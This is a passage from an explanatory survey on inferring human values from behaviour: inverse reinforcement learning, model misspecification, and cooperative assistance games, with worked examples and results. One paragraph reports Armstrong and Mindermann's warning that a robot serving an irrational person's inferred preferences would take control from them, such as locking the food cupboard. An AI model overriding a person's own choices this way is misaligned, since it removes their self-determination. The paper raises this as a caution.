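That is often reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values and rationality are unstable. The order of questions can change what people say they value. In a 1974 study by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People also have blind spots about their own biases. If a machine asks someone about cake at breakfast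 and again after dinner, it may get two different answers, and it would need a further assumption to choose between them.

### Learning the planner from data

A person's bias can even help a machine infer their values, if the bias is known. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person would move away from a hole whatever the rewards nearby, so their move gives no evidence about which reward they prefer. An optimistic person would take the risk and head for the larger reward, which shows their preference. But it is hard to find out which bias a person has.

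Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. That assumption alone doesn't rule out reversed signs, so they also assumed either that the machine knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

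One approach uses a neural network to model how the person plans. The network takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. If the rewards for some tasks are known, the machine first trains the network on those tasks, then holds it fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour in the other tasks. If no rewards are known, it first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

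Shah and colleagues tested this on 14 × 14 grids with simulated people. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, impulsive, overconfident or underconfident. Each type had versions with and without random errors. The table shows the share of the maximum reward a machine would get by planning with the inferred reward, averaged over all types.

| What the machine assumes or learns | Share of maximum reward |
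|---|---|
| Assumes the person is optimal | 67% |
| Assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learns the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86% |
| Learns the planner from a random start | 3% |

Learning the biases did better than assuming a standard model, but the neural network was an imprecise planner. When the simulated person was optimal, both learning methods reached 86–87%, while an exact planning algorithm that correctly assumed optimality reached 98%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need a middle ground between learning biases from data and building in known ones.

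The last row of the table illustrates the theorem. Without the push towards optimality, the network can't determine from the data whether the person is seeking a reward or avoiding its negative. This version learned almost nothing about what the person wanted, yet it was the best at predicting what the simulated people would do on new maps. For the optimal person, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. A designer who chose between the two by testing their predictions would therefore have picked the version that learned less about the person's values.

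The assumptions are also harder to satisfy with real people. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. A machine might learn how someone plans from tasks with an obvious goal, such as catching a train, then use that planner to interpret their choice about the cake. This could mislead the machine if the person is never late for a train but is impulsive about food.

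A machine can infer less about a person's values when it makes weaker assumptions about how they behave. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that the person is learning, and that their average regret shrinks towards zero over time. In general, the machine can then infer which action the person prefers in each state, but not how they rank the others. If the machine assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, it can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the person visits each state. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action, which is a strange assumption about someone who is still learning.

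### Inferring beliefs as well as preferences

Economists face a similar problem when they try to work out both what people want and what they believe. In dynamic discrete choice, the branch of economics that infers preferences from sequences of decisions, behaviour depends on rewards, on beliefs about what each action leads to, and on how much people discount the future. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* counts 211 unknowns in a problem with ten states and two actions, while the person's choices provide only ten numbers.

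The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. In the cake example, this implies that the person knows the health risks, so if they eat the cake anyway, a standard model has to conclude that it is worth it to them. According to the survey, IRL methods that work directly from observed transitions, without modelling people's beliefs, make the same assumption implicitly.

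Researchers can also infer a person's beliefs from known rewards. The survey describes a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. This assumption let the researchers infer what the servers believed about their chances with different serves, and they attributed the servers' poor choices to distorted beliefs. The approach works for tennis because everyone knows the aim of the game.

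*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes that attention takes effort, and that people choose how much attention to give and then do the best they can with what they notice. It gives a set of inequalities that hold exactly when someone's choices in several environments fit these assumptions, and returns the range of preferences and effort requirements that would explain those choices. Someone who absent-mindedly finishes a cake while watching television could count as rational if keeping track of what they ate would have taken too much effort. The method allows for mistakes caused by inattention, but it assumes that the person decides sensibly when to risk them.

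According to the 2026 survey, there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling whether they choose badly because they can't work out the best option or because their beliefs are irrational.

### Limiting how wrong the person can be

A designer may be able to say how bad someone's mistakes are without knowing what causes them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask the designer to declare an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. The machine keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

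They prove that this can recover the right set of rewards even if none of the demonstrators is close to optimal, as long as their demonstrations together cover enough of the task. In one experiment, each simulated demonstrator knew only one of 20 teleporting shortcuts across a grid. The researchers scored truly optimal behaviour under the inferred reward and measured how far it fell short of the best possible score. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.39 to 0.04. With maximum entropy IRL, which gives higher rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, it barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.55.

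They also tested the method on a small language model, using demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. With all five, the model preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 75% of the time. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

A limit on mistakes is a useful normative assumption because it excludes the worst candidate rewards. Under the sign-reversed reward, a fairly competent person would be doing almost as badly as possible, which would exceed any strict limit. But constant rewards always satisfy the limit, so the machine needs a rule for choosing among the remaining candidates. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues choose the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy known to be bad.

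When the limits are unknown, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest adjusting them by trial and error while checking performance on separate data. This requires being able to recognise a correct answer. But to set a limit for the person eating the cake, the designer would have to know how bad eating it is by that person's own values, which is what the machine was supposed to infer.

### Looking inside the person

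The theorem shows that even unlimited data about behaviour can't identify a person's values without an assumption about how they plan or what they want. A machine can still predict or imitate the person, or rely on a good assumption. Google Maps relies on the assumption that drivers choose routes roughly in their own interest, which seems safe for most trips. It is much less safe to assume that people act in their own interest when they decide whether to eat cake.

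The theorem doesn't rule out studying how people reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one possible hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. If she wants money, she has probably judged from the cards that she will win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she has probably judged from his manner that she will lose. These two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. Someone who could read her reasoning as a computer program would see whether it estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when those chances were high or low.

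In a later post, *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong describes a short program that could do this for some artificial agents. It searches an agent's code for one part that assigns numbers to histories and another that uses those numbers to choose actions, then returns the first as the reward. The program can be much simpler than the reward it finds, so a designer could specify how to look for a person's values without writing them down. On a human brain, this program would find nothing and return a trivial reward. Armstrong hopes for a more complex version with built-in assumptions about how people work, which would also have to combine what it finds into a coherent whole.

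A machine that correctly separated someone's values from their mistakes would still have a reason to prevent those mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. Their model has no separate notion of self-determination, so a machine that correctly inferred that someone wanted to diet would lock the food cupboard, unless the reward also included the person's wish to decide for themselves.

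## What does a wrong model of the person cost?

A machine can't separate a person's values from their mistakes using behaviour alone, so it has to assume a model of how the person chooses. That model will always be at least slightly wrong. This is tolerable if a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward, which depends on the kind of error and on the information the machine already has about the reward.

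### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, studied people who hold false beliefs or discount the future inconsistently. They model the inconsistency as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value and k measures impatience. If each step is a day and k is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so the person takes $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind on day 30. Discounting by a constant gamma can't produce this reversal, because each extra day shrinks a reward by the same factor.

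In their main scenario, someone is looking for a place to eat, and the shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. Suppose a doughnut gives 6 units of pleasure on arrival and takes away 6 a minute later, while a meal at the café gives 2 on arrival and 3 a minute later. The doughnut shop is three minutes from home and the café is five. Let k be 1 per minute.

| | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
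| Total without discounting | 0 | 5 |
| Value as seen from home | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Value as seen from the doughnut shop's door | 3.00 | 1.42 |

A "naive" person, who doesn't foresee the change, sets out for the café and ends up eating a doughnut. A "sophisticated" person foresees it and takes a detour. If the detour takes seven minutes, the café is still worth 0.58 as seen from home, which is more than the doughnut is worth.

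Evans and colleagues gave their algorithm three trips by the same person, who ate doughnuts twice and once took the long way round to the café. A machine that assumes noisy rationality infers that the person prefers doughnuts. It has to treat the detour as a random error, which also makes its predictions of the person's next choice less certain. Evans and colleagues' algorithm also allows for temptation. The detour makes sense if the person prefers the café but doesn't trust themselves near doughnuts, and the same weakness would explain the other two trips. The algorithm gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, and a higher one if it starts by assuming that large random errors are less likely.

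The researchers showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54% inferred that the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That may not be a majority, but anyone who simply counted meals would have answered doughnuts. In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen the person choose the café rated temptation as the best explanation for both the doughnut stop and the detour. People without that background more often suggested a simple preference or a false belief, for instance that the person was heading for a noodle shop they wrongly thought was open. The algorithm ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest.

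The corrected inference makes its own normative assumption, that the undiscounted total measures what the person values. Evans and colleagues checked the inference only against other people's judgements, and they acknowledge that the field needs a better standard.

### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors are harmless when data is unlimited. Let f be the model that the machine assumes and g the way the person really chooses, each of which turns a reward function into a policy. If the true reward is R, the machine observes the policy g(R) and infers some reward R′ for which

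f(R′) = g(R)

The model f is robust to this error if the inferred reward R′ is always equivalent to the person's true reward R. Skalse and Abate prove that, if inference with f recovers an equivalent reward when f is correct, then f is robust exactly when the person behaves as f predicts for someone with a reward equivalent to R.

They use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires the two rewards to have the same best policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

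| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimiser | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong beta |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong noise level, the counterpart of beta |

Boltzmann rationality is therefore a much safer assumption than perfect optimality. It fails for the doughnut eater because the choice they make most often at the shop's door is not the best one.

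A wrong beta is harmless only when the scale of the rewards is free. The machine then infers rewards that are all too large or too small by the same factor, so their order is still right. In the flat with the cleaning machine, the scale is not free, because the designer fixed the value of a clean floor at 1 and left only theta, the cost of noise, unknown. Suppose the person, while working, runs the vacuum on 20% of the occasions when the floor is dirty. The log-odds are −1.4, which must equal beta × (1 − theta). With a beta of 1, theta is 2.4, but with a beta of 2 it is 1.7. A new vacuum that is half as loud would be worth −0.2 in the first case and 0.15 in the second, so a machine that assumes a beta of 2 when the true beta is 1 could run it against the person's wishes.

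A wrong beta can also matter when a machine uses the reward in new environments. Villin and colleagues infer rewards from several environments and find that their guarantees still hold with the wrong beta, but with an added error proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

The 2023 results classify two rewards only as equivalent or not, so they don't distinguish small errors from large ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the distance between rewards. Its method removes differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as those from potential shaping, scales both rewards to the same size, and measures the remaining difference. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all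 pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. A small distance guarantees a small regret relative to the range of possible returns.

Suppose the machine assumes a discount factor of gamma-1, but the person's is gamma-2. Skalse and Abate prove that, however close the two discount factors are, the machine can't guarantee that the reward it infers is within any given distance below 0.5 of the true reward. The theorem covers every model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including all three in the table, and every environment in which actions affect what happens next.

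The proof uses potential shaping. Take the walker again, with a discount factor of 0.9, so that going forward to the café is worth 0.9 and the detour to the kiosk 0.5. Suppose the machine knows the kiosk's value and beta, but assumes a discount factor of 0.89. To explain the walker's choices, it needs rewards r1 and r2 for the two steps to the café such that

r1 + 0.89 × r2 = 0.9

The values 0.01 and 1 fit and are almost right, but 89.01 and −99 fit just as well. If the machine later plans with the correct discount factor, the second pair makes going forward worth 89.01 − 0.9 × 99 = −0.09, so the machine sends the walker to the kiosk. In general, giving the square between the two steps a potential of x doesn't change the value of going forward under gamma-1, but changes it by (gamma-1 − gamma-2) × x under gamma-2. A large enough x can outweigh everything else in the reward.

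The example also shows how the damage can be avoided. A machine that keeps using 0.89 in the same environment will still choose the café, because its reward reproduces the walker's choices when combined with that discount factor, so the errors in the two cancel out. Reversing the choice also takes an extreme reward. With an assumed discount factor of 0.89, x has to be above 41, compared with 5 for a factor of 0.8. An algorithm that is biased toward small rewards would probably stay close to the truth in both cases.

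Designers can't expect to know the discount factor exactly, since published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. The same theorem holds for a wrong model of how the environment responds to actions. In Skalse and Abate's example, the ground is slippery, so someone who steps right moves straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Stepping right earns 1 on average under both rewards, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the machine assumes that nobody slips, it will go right under the first reward and left under the second.

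Skalse and Abate also show that if choice probabilities vary smoothly with the reward, even a tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking. A machine that estimates the policy from limited data will always make such errors. For example, someone might have coffee on 50.1% of mornings and tea on the rest, and the machine might estimate 49.9% for coffee. The distance scales both rewards to the same size, so this small error produces the largest possible distance. But unless beta is very low, this person is nearly indifferent and loses little by getting tea.

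### Why typical errors are smaller

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion, although they begin with a negative theorem. They show that when actions are continuous, for any set of demonstrations there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong.

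In one example, a person with a theta near 0 prefers low settings on a dial that runs from 0 to 1, but is also irrationally drawn to a very narrow range next to 1. The range is so narrow that their overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's prediction. But if the only demonstration falls inside it, the machine infers a theta near 1. The example only works if the bias lies exactly where the data happens to be, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

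Their positive theorem averages over the demonstrations a person might give:

average of (inferred theta − true theta)² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D measures how far the person's choice probabilities are from the model's, as a KL divergence averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as theta moves away from its best value. The theorem requires this sharpness everywhere, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising theta has made an action less attractive, raising it further must never make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample, a 3 × 3 grid in which going up is best when theta is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

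The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For a wrong discount factor, they prove that D is at most

2 × number of actions × largest reward × |gamma-1 − gamma-2| / ((1 − gamma-1)(1 − gamma-2))

With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this limit is 500. A model in which the person chooses completely at random among the five actions has a D of at most 1.6.

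The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound. In small grids, the machine inferred the value of a distant goal from simulated people who could also stop at a nearer place worth 1. Some underestimated the 30% risk of slipping, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft on a pad. The machine had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so their flights were misleading evidence about where they wanted to land. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the ten players, then mixed it in increasing proportions into a model that assumed near-perfect play. The inferred position became more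 accurate as the model came closer to the players' real behaviour. According to Skalse and Abate, wrong models also led to large errors in the experiments in *Human irrationality*, and the errors shrank as the models improved.

These results are consistent with the 2024 theorems. The machine in each of Hong and colleagues' experiments learned only one number, so it could never infer a reward like 89.01 and −99. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward and consider the worst one. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward fits the data best, for leaving log-concavity mostly unexamined, and for measuring the distance between rewards directly, since two very small rewards can be close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

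Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some rewards in advance can remove their negative results. For instance, if only one step in the environment is allowed to carry any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best, so assuming the wrong one does no harm. But the true reward has to be among those that remain. That is easy to ensure in Lunar Lander, where the designers know everything about the goal except the position of the pad, and much harder when a machine has to learn what someone wants from their life.

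### A wrong list of options

A wrong list of options can also mislead the machine, as it did when the tea had run out. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack that contains more. A machine that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The machine can't detect this mistake from the purchase. If the shopper had bought something missing from its list, it would know the list was wrong and could fall back on some safe behaviour.

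Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across grids with lava, and gave the machine a wrong list of the routes each person could have shown. They compared its return with that of a machine given the right list. The median loss was zero for every kind of wrong list they tested, because the errors usually didn't change the machine's belief enough to alter its route.

They also prove that some wrong lists do no harm on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from the true list as from the list the machine assumes, and the two lists are equally likely to have their roles reversed. Swapping them turns any loss into an equal gain, so the average loss is zero. Gains are possible because a wrong list sometimes happens to push the machine's belief towards the true reward.

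Losses were largest when the best option was on the machine's list but not the person's, and the person's list also had options missing from the machine's. These losses could be ten times as large as the largest in otherwise similar cases. In the extreme case, the person chooses the option on the machine's list that is worst by their own values, and the machine infers the opposite of what they want.

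A fairly natural bias can also lead to poor inference. In one experiment, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. People might have the same bias, because "goal" suggests a finish. The person therefore demonstrated a long route through lava. The machine treated the goal as one feature among several, and its model of the person also included routes that ended elsewhere, one of which avoided the lava. As a result, it inferred a very inaccurate reward, which lowered its return by 0.666.

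### People who are still learning

Someone new to a streaming service may watch documentaries and comedies for weeks before discovering that they prefer thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (May 2026) considers how to infer the preferences of such a person. Its weaker assumption, that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero, isn't enough to infer how they rank anything below their favourite. For example, someone who watches thrillers every night may enjoy nothing else or enjoy everything equally.

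The machine can still make good recommendations by suggesting whatever the person chose last. If each evening is worth between 0 and 1, the machine's total regret is at most 1 more than the upper bound on the person's total regret. When the best choice depends on the situation, the machine suggests the person's last choice in that situation, and the extra regret is at most the number of situations.

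The stronger assumption is that the person makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on their current estimates of how good each option is, and that these estimates approach the truth. The machine can then infer a reward from how often the person has chosen each option so far:

R(option) = (1/beta) × (log of the option's share − average of the logs of all shares)

Suppose someone has watched 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 documentaries, and beta is 1. The inferred rewards are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96, up to a constant. If the person's total error over T evenings grows no faster than the square root of T, the machine's total error grows at nearly the same rate, so its average error per evening approaches zero. Most of the bound on the machine's error comes from its limited data, and less from the person's inexperience.

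The guarantee requires a known beta and rewards that don't vary by chance. It applies only once the person has tried every option, and it is weak if they choose some options very rarely. Researchers don't yet know whether a machine can learn to predict the person's eventual choice probabilities equally fast. Hong and colleagues also simulated Lunar Lander players who were still learning, and inferred the pad's position more accurately from players who were further along in their training. The 2026 method gives every evening the same weight, so after a long period of exploration, the machine will keep overestimating how much the person likes the genres they have given up.

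## What changes when the person and the machine act as a team?

In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine usually watches a person who behaves as though nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in building a helpful machine this way. The first is that the machine could adopt the person's desires as its own, such as wanting coffee in the morning. This is easy to fix by giving the machine the permanent objective of maximising the person's reward.

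The other flaw is that efficient behaviour teaches the machine poorly. Someone who makes a cup of coffee as quickly as possible doesn't show the machine where the spare coffee is, or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate. A person who wanted the machine's help later would show it these things. The machine might ask what the steam button does, or make an undrinkable first cup under the person's guidance. Standard IRL can't account for any of this because it assumes that the person acts only to complete the task.

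### The rules of the game

A CIRL game keeps the states S and the discount factor gamma of a Markov decision process, but has two players. The rest of the game consists of:

- AP and AM, the actions available to the person and to the machine
- T(s′ | s, aP, aM), the chance of each next state after both have acted
- Theta, the set of possible values of the reward parameters theta
- R(s, aP, aM; theta), the reward that both players share
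- P0, the probabilities of each starting state and each value of theta

At the start, a state and a theta are drawn at random from P0. Both players know P0, but only the person sees theta. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and observe each other's choice. Both then get the same reward, but the machine can't see how large it is.

Because the person and the machine share a reward, the person gains by teaching whenever a better-informed machine would be more useful, and the machine gains by learning. Neither teaching nor learning needs a separate reward. On the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell called CIRL the simplest case of an assistance game. He is ultimately concerned with situations that involve many people, changing goals and much hidden information.

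Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) defined an earlier, similar model, the hidden-goal MDP, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. The assistant can see the state and the person's actions but not the person's goal. In one of their applications, someone clicks through folders to find a file, and the assistant offers shortcuts to the folder they probably want. The person's policy is fixed in this model. It doesn't have to be optimal, but unlike in a CIRL game, the person can't change it to help the assistant.

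### Planning for both players

Planning for a team is very hard in general if each member has private information, because the best action can depend on everything each has seen. In a CIRL game, theta is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this in their first theorem to prove that any CIRL game can be turned into a single-agent POMDP with |S| × |Theta| hidden states.

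That agent is an imaginary coordinator that sees everything except theta. At each step, the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the person a rule, such as "shut the study door if the noise bothers you, and leave it open if it doesn't". The person's action is evidence about theta, which the coordinator uses to update its belief by Bayes' rule. The machine sees the same evidence, so it can track the same belief.

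The flat with the cleaning machine has four states and two values of theta, so the POMDP has eight hidden states. But if the person and the machine have three actions each, the coordinator has to choose among 3² × 3 = 27 combinations of rule and action at every step. With ten values of theta, there are 177,147. The theorem makes the problem much easier than general team planning, but it is still hard. Fern and colleagues prove that even when the person's policy is fixed, planning for a hidden goal is as hard in the worst case as solving POMDPs in general.

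The theorem also assumes that the two players can agree on their rules before the person learns theta. Nobody can program a person to follow such an agreement, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open how two independent players would find compatible strategies. More recently, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for players who interact repeatedly, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. They measure success by the gap between the pair's reward and the reward the best joint policies would have produced.

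### Why an expert demonstration is not the best lesson

In many uses of IRL, the person first demonstrates a task and the machine then works alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as a CIRL game with a learning phase and a deployment phase. Their second theorem shows that in the deployment phase the machine should act on the average theta under its belief, which extends Ramachandran and Amir's result about acting on the average reward.

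The third theorem is about the learning phase. If the machine expects an expert, meaning someone who maximises the reward of the demonstration itself, then in some games the person does better by demonstrating something else. The proof is an example in which a paperclip is worth theta and a staple 1 − theta, with theta between 0 and 1. The machine starts out treating all values of theta as equally likely. The person makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The machine watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

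An expert makes two staples if theta is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A machine that sees two staples therefore infers that theta is between 0 and 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it infers that theta is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, because that is worth 50 and 90 of either item would be worth 45. Now suppose theta is actually 0.49.

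| The person makes | Worth | The machine makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

By giving up 0.02 in the demonstration, the person gains 4.1 afterwards. To find every theta for which this is worthwhile, compare the totals. Starting with two staples leads to 92 staples, worth 92 × (1 − theta). Starting with two paperclips leads to 92 paperclips, worth 92 × theta. Starting with one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever theta is. One of each is therefore best when

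51 ≥ 92 × (1 − theta) and 51 ≥ 92 × theta

so theta must lie between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. If the machine knows that the person follows this rule, its best replies stay the same, so neither of them can gain by changing strategy alone.

The theorem shows only that such games exist, and in this one, teaching makes little difference on average. Across all values of theta, the average total is 69 with expert demonstrations and about 69.3 with the new rule, which changes what the person does for only 11% of those values.

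Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran an experiment on a grid. A simulated person steered a robot for the first half of the time, after which the machine started from a random square and acted alone. The reward of each square was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, which measured closeness to certain points, and the machine inferred the weights by maximum entropy IRL. The expert demonstrator went straight to the best square and stayed there, which taught the machine little about the rest of the grid. The instructive demonstrator chose the path with the highest value of

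theta·f(path) − eta × (distance between f(path) and the target totals)²

Here f(path) lists the path's feature totals, as before. The target totals are the ones the machine would expect on average from someone with the true theta, and eta sets how much reward to give up in order to teach. In one grid with two high-reward areas, the instructive path visited both.

Each kind of demonstrator taught the machine 500 randomly drawn reward settings. With both 3 and 10 features, the instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and more accurate inferred rewards (p < 0.0001). The gain in accuracy was larger with 3 features, probably because three weights are easier to teach than ten. But the simulated teacher's demonstrations relied on exact knowledge of the machine's algorithm, which a real person would be unlikely to have.

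A follow-up varied how reliable the machine assumed the demonstrator to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate level, because a machine that assumes either random or perfect behaviour learns little even from a demonstrator who is trying to teach it.

*The assistive multi-armed bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who is still finding out what they like. The person chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, while the machine sees the choices but not the rewards. People who do better alone don't always do better with the machine's help, because a person whose choices communicate the rewards more clearly can gain more from that help.

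### Pedagogic people and pragmatic machines

A pedagogic person chooses actions partly to inform the machine. A pragmatic machine interprets actions assuming the person chose them this way. In the grid experiment, the person was pedagogic, but the machine still interpreted every demonstration as an expert's. If the machine expects to be taught, the person can adjust to that expectation, the machine can adjust in turn, and so on without end. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) avoids this regress by looking for a pair of strategies that already fit each other.

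They assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational, can see the machine's next action coming, and can estimate b, the machine's current belief about theta. Let Q(s, b, aP, aM; theta) be the best return the team can expect after the person takes action aP and the machine takes action aM. Then

P(aP | s, b, aM; theta) is proportional to exp(beta × Q(s, b, aP, aM; theta))

new b(theta) is proportional to P(aP | s, b, aM; theta) × b(theta)

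The person's choice is pedagogic because Q takes into account what the machine will believe next and how it will then act. The machine's update is pragmatic because it uses this model of the person's choice. The two equations are circular because Q and the new belief depend on each other. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task, finding a Q and an update that are consistent at every step. The person in this model teaches only as far as this helps to get the task done.

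In their example, a person wants to make soup, but the machine initially believes they want salad. Only the salad needs spinach. At one point the person waits instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic machine infers that someone who wanted salad would have added it, and switches to soup. A machine using standard IRL observes the same actions but assumes that the person acts as if the machine already knew the goal. Such a person might leave the spinach to the machine, so waiting is poor evidence against salad, and the machine never infers the right recipe.

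Fisac and colleagues also computed how often a simulated person and a machine would cook the right one of four recipes.

| Reliability of the person | Standard IRL | Pedagogic person and pragmatic machine |
|---|---|---|
| beta = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| beta = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| beta = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

A very unreliable person gains little, because their actions communicate almost nothing under either approach. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also reports higher returns for CIRL than for IRL in a cooking task, using a method that can solve somewhat larger games. These comparisons favour the pragmatic machine, because the simulated people behave exactly as its model predicts.

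The equations can also have several solutions. Suppose the person can press a red or a blue button to ask the machine for a red or a blue object. Matching the colours works, but so does reversing them, as long as both players use the same convention. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on the most obvious convention, and think machines will have to do this too.

### Learning and acting at the same time

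An assistance game also lets the machine start helping before it has finished learning. In 2020, Rohin Shah and colleagues compared this with reward learning, in which one part of the system estimates the reward and a separate part then acts on the estimate. On the podcast TalkRL, Shah explained the difference with the example of a robot baking a pie for Alice. She is at the office, and the robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so the robot can make the crust first, ask Alice about the filling when she gets home, and then finish the pie.

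Suppose Alice will be home in an hour, the crust takes an hour, and filling and baking the pie take another. The right pie is worth 1, the wrong pie is worth nothing, and gamma is 0.9 per hour.

| Plan | Ready after | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the filling and start now | 2 hours | 0.27 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then start | 3 hours | 0.73 |
| Make the crust, ask Alice, then fill it | 2 hours | 0.81 |

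A system that must finish learning before it acts can't follow the last plan. An assistance game with the same restriction, where all the communication happens before any of the machine's other actions, is equivalent to reward learning.

Shah describes two further advantages. A machine that plans while it learns can tell which questions are worth asking. A household robot that is only trying to learn theta might sensibly ask when the person likes to eat dinner, but it could also ask where they would hide if aliens landed. The answer would reveal something about the person's reward function, but it is unlikely to affect what the robot does. The machine can also learn from what the person is doing now and help immediately. If it sees them getting out the ingredients for a pie, it can fetch a mixing bowl. A reward learner could watch the person bake one pie and then help with the next. *AssistanceZero*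 (2025), which tackles larger assistance games, similarly criticizes autocomplete tools such as Copilot for predicting or replacing the user's actions instead of complementing them.

These are the advantages of an ideal machine that reasons perfectly about its own future learning. Shah says the comparison doesn't address how to build one. He also distinguishes how people train a system from how it behaves once trained, so RLHF could in principle produce a machine that acts as an assistant in this sense.

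### People who are not teaching

A pragmatic machine can misread someone who is just doing the task. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call such a person literal, and they also call a machine literal if it expects such a person. In their example, the machine knows that walking on the pavement is fine but not whether walking on the grass is. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass isn't allowed, both take the pavement.

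Suppose the machine starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal machine lowers that probability to one third, (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1), while a pragmatic machine lowers it to zero. If the person was literal, the pragmatic machine has become certain on weak evidence. If the person was teaching, the literal machine has moved in the right direction but not far enough.

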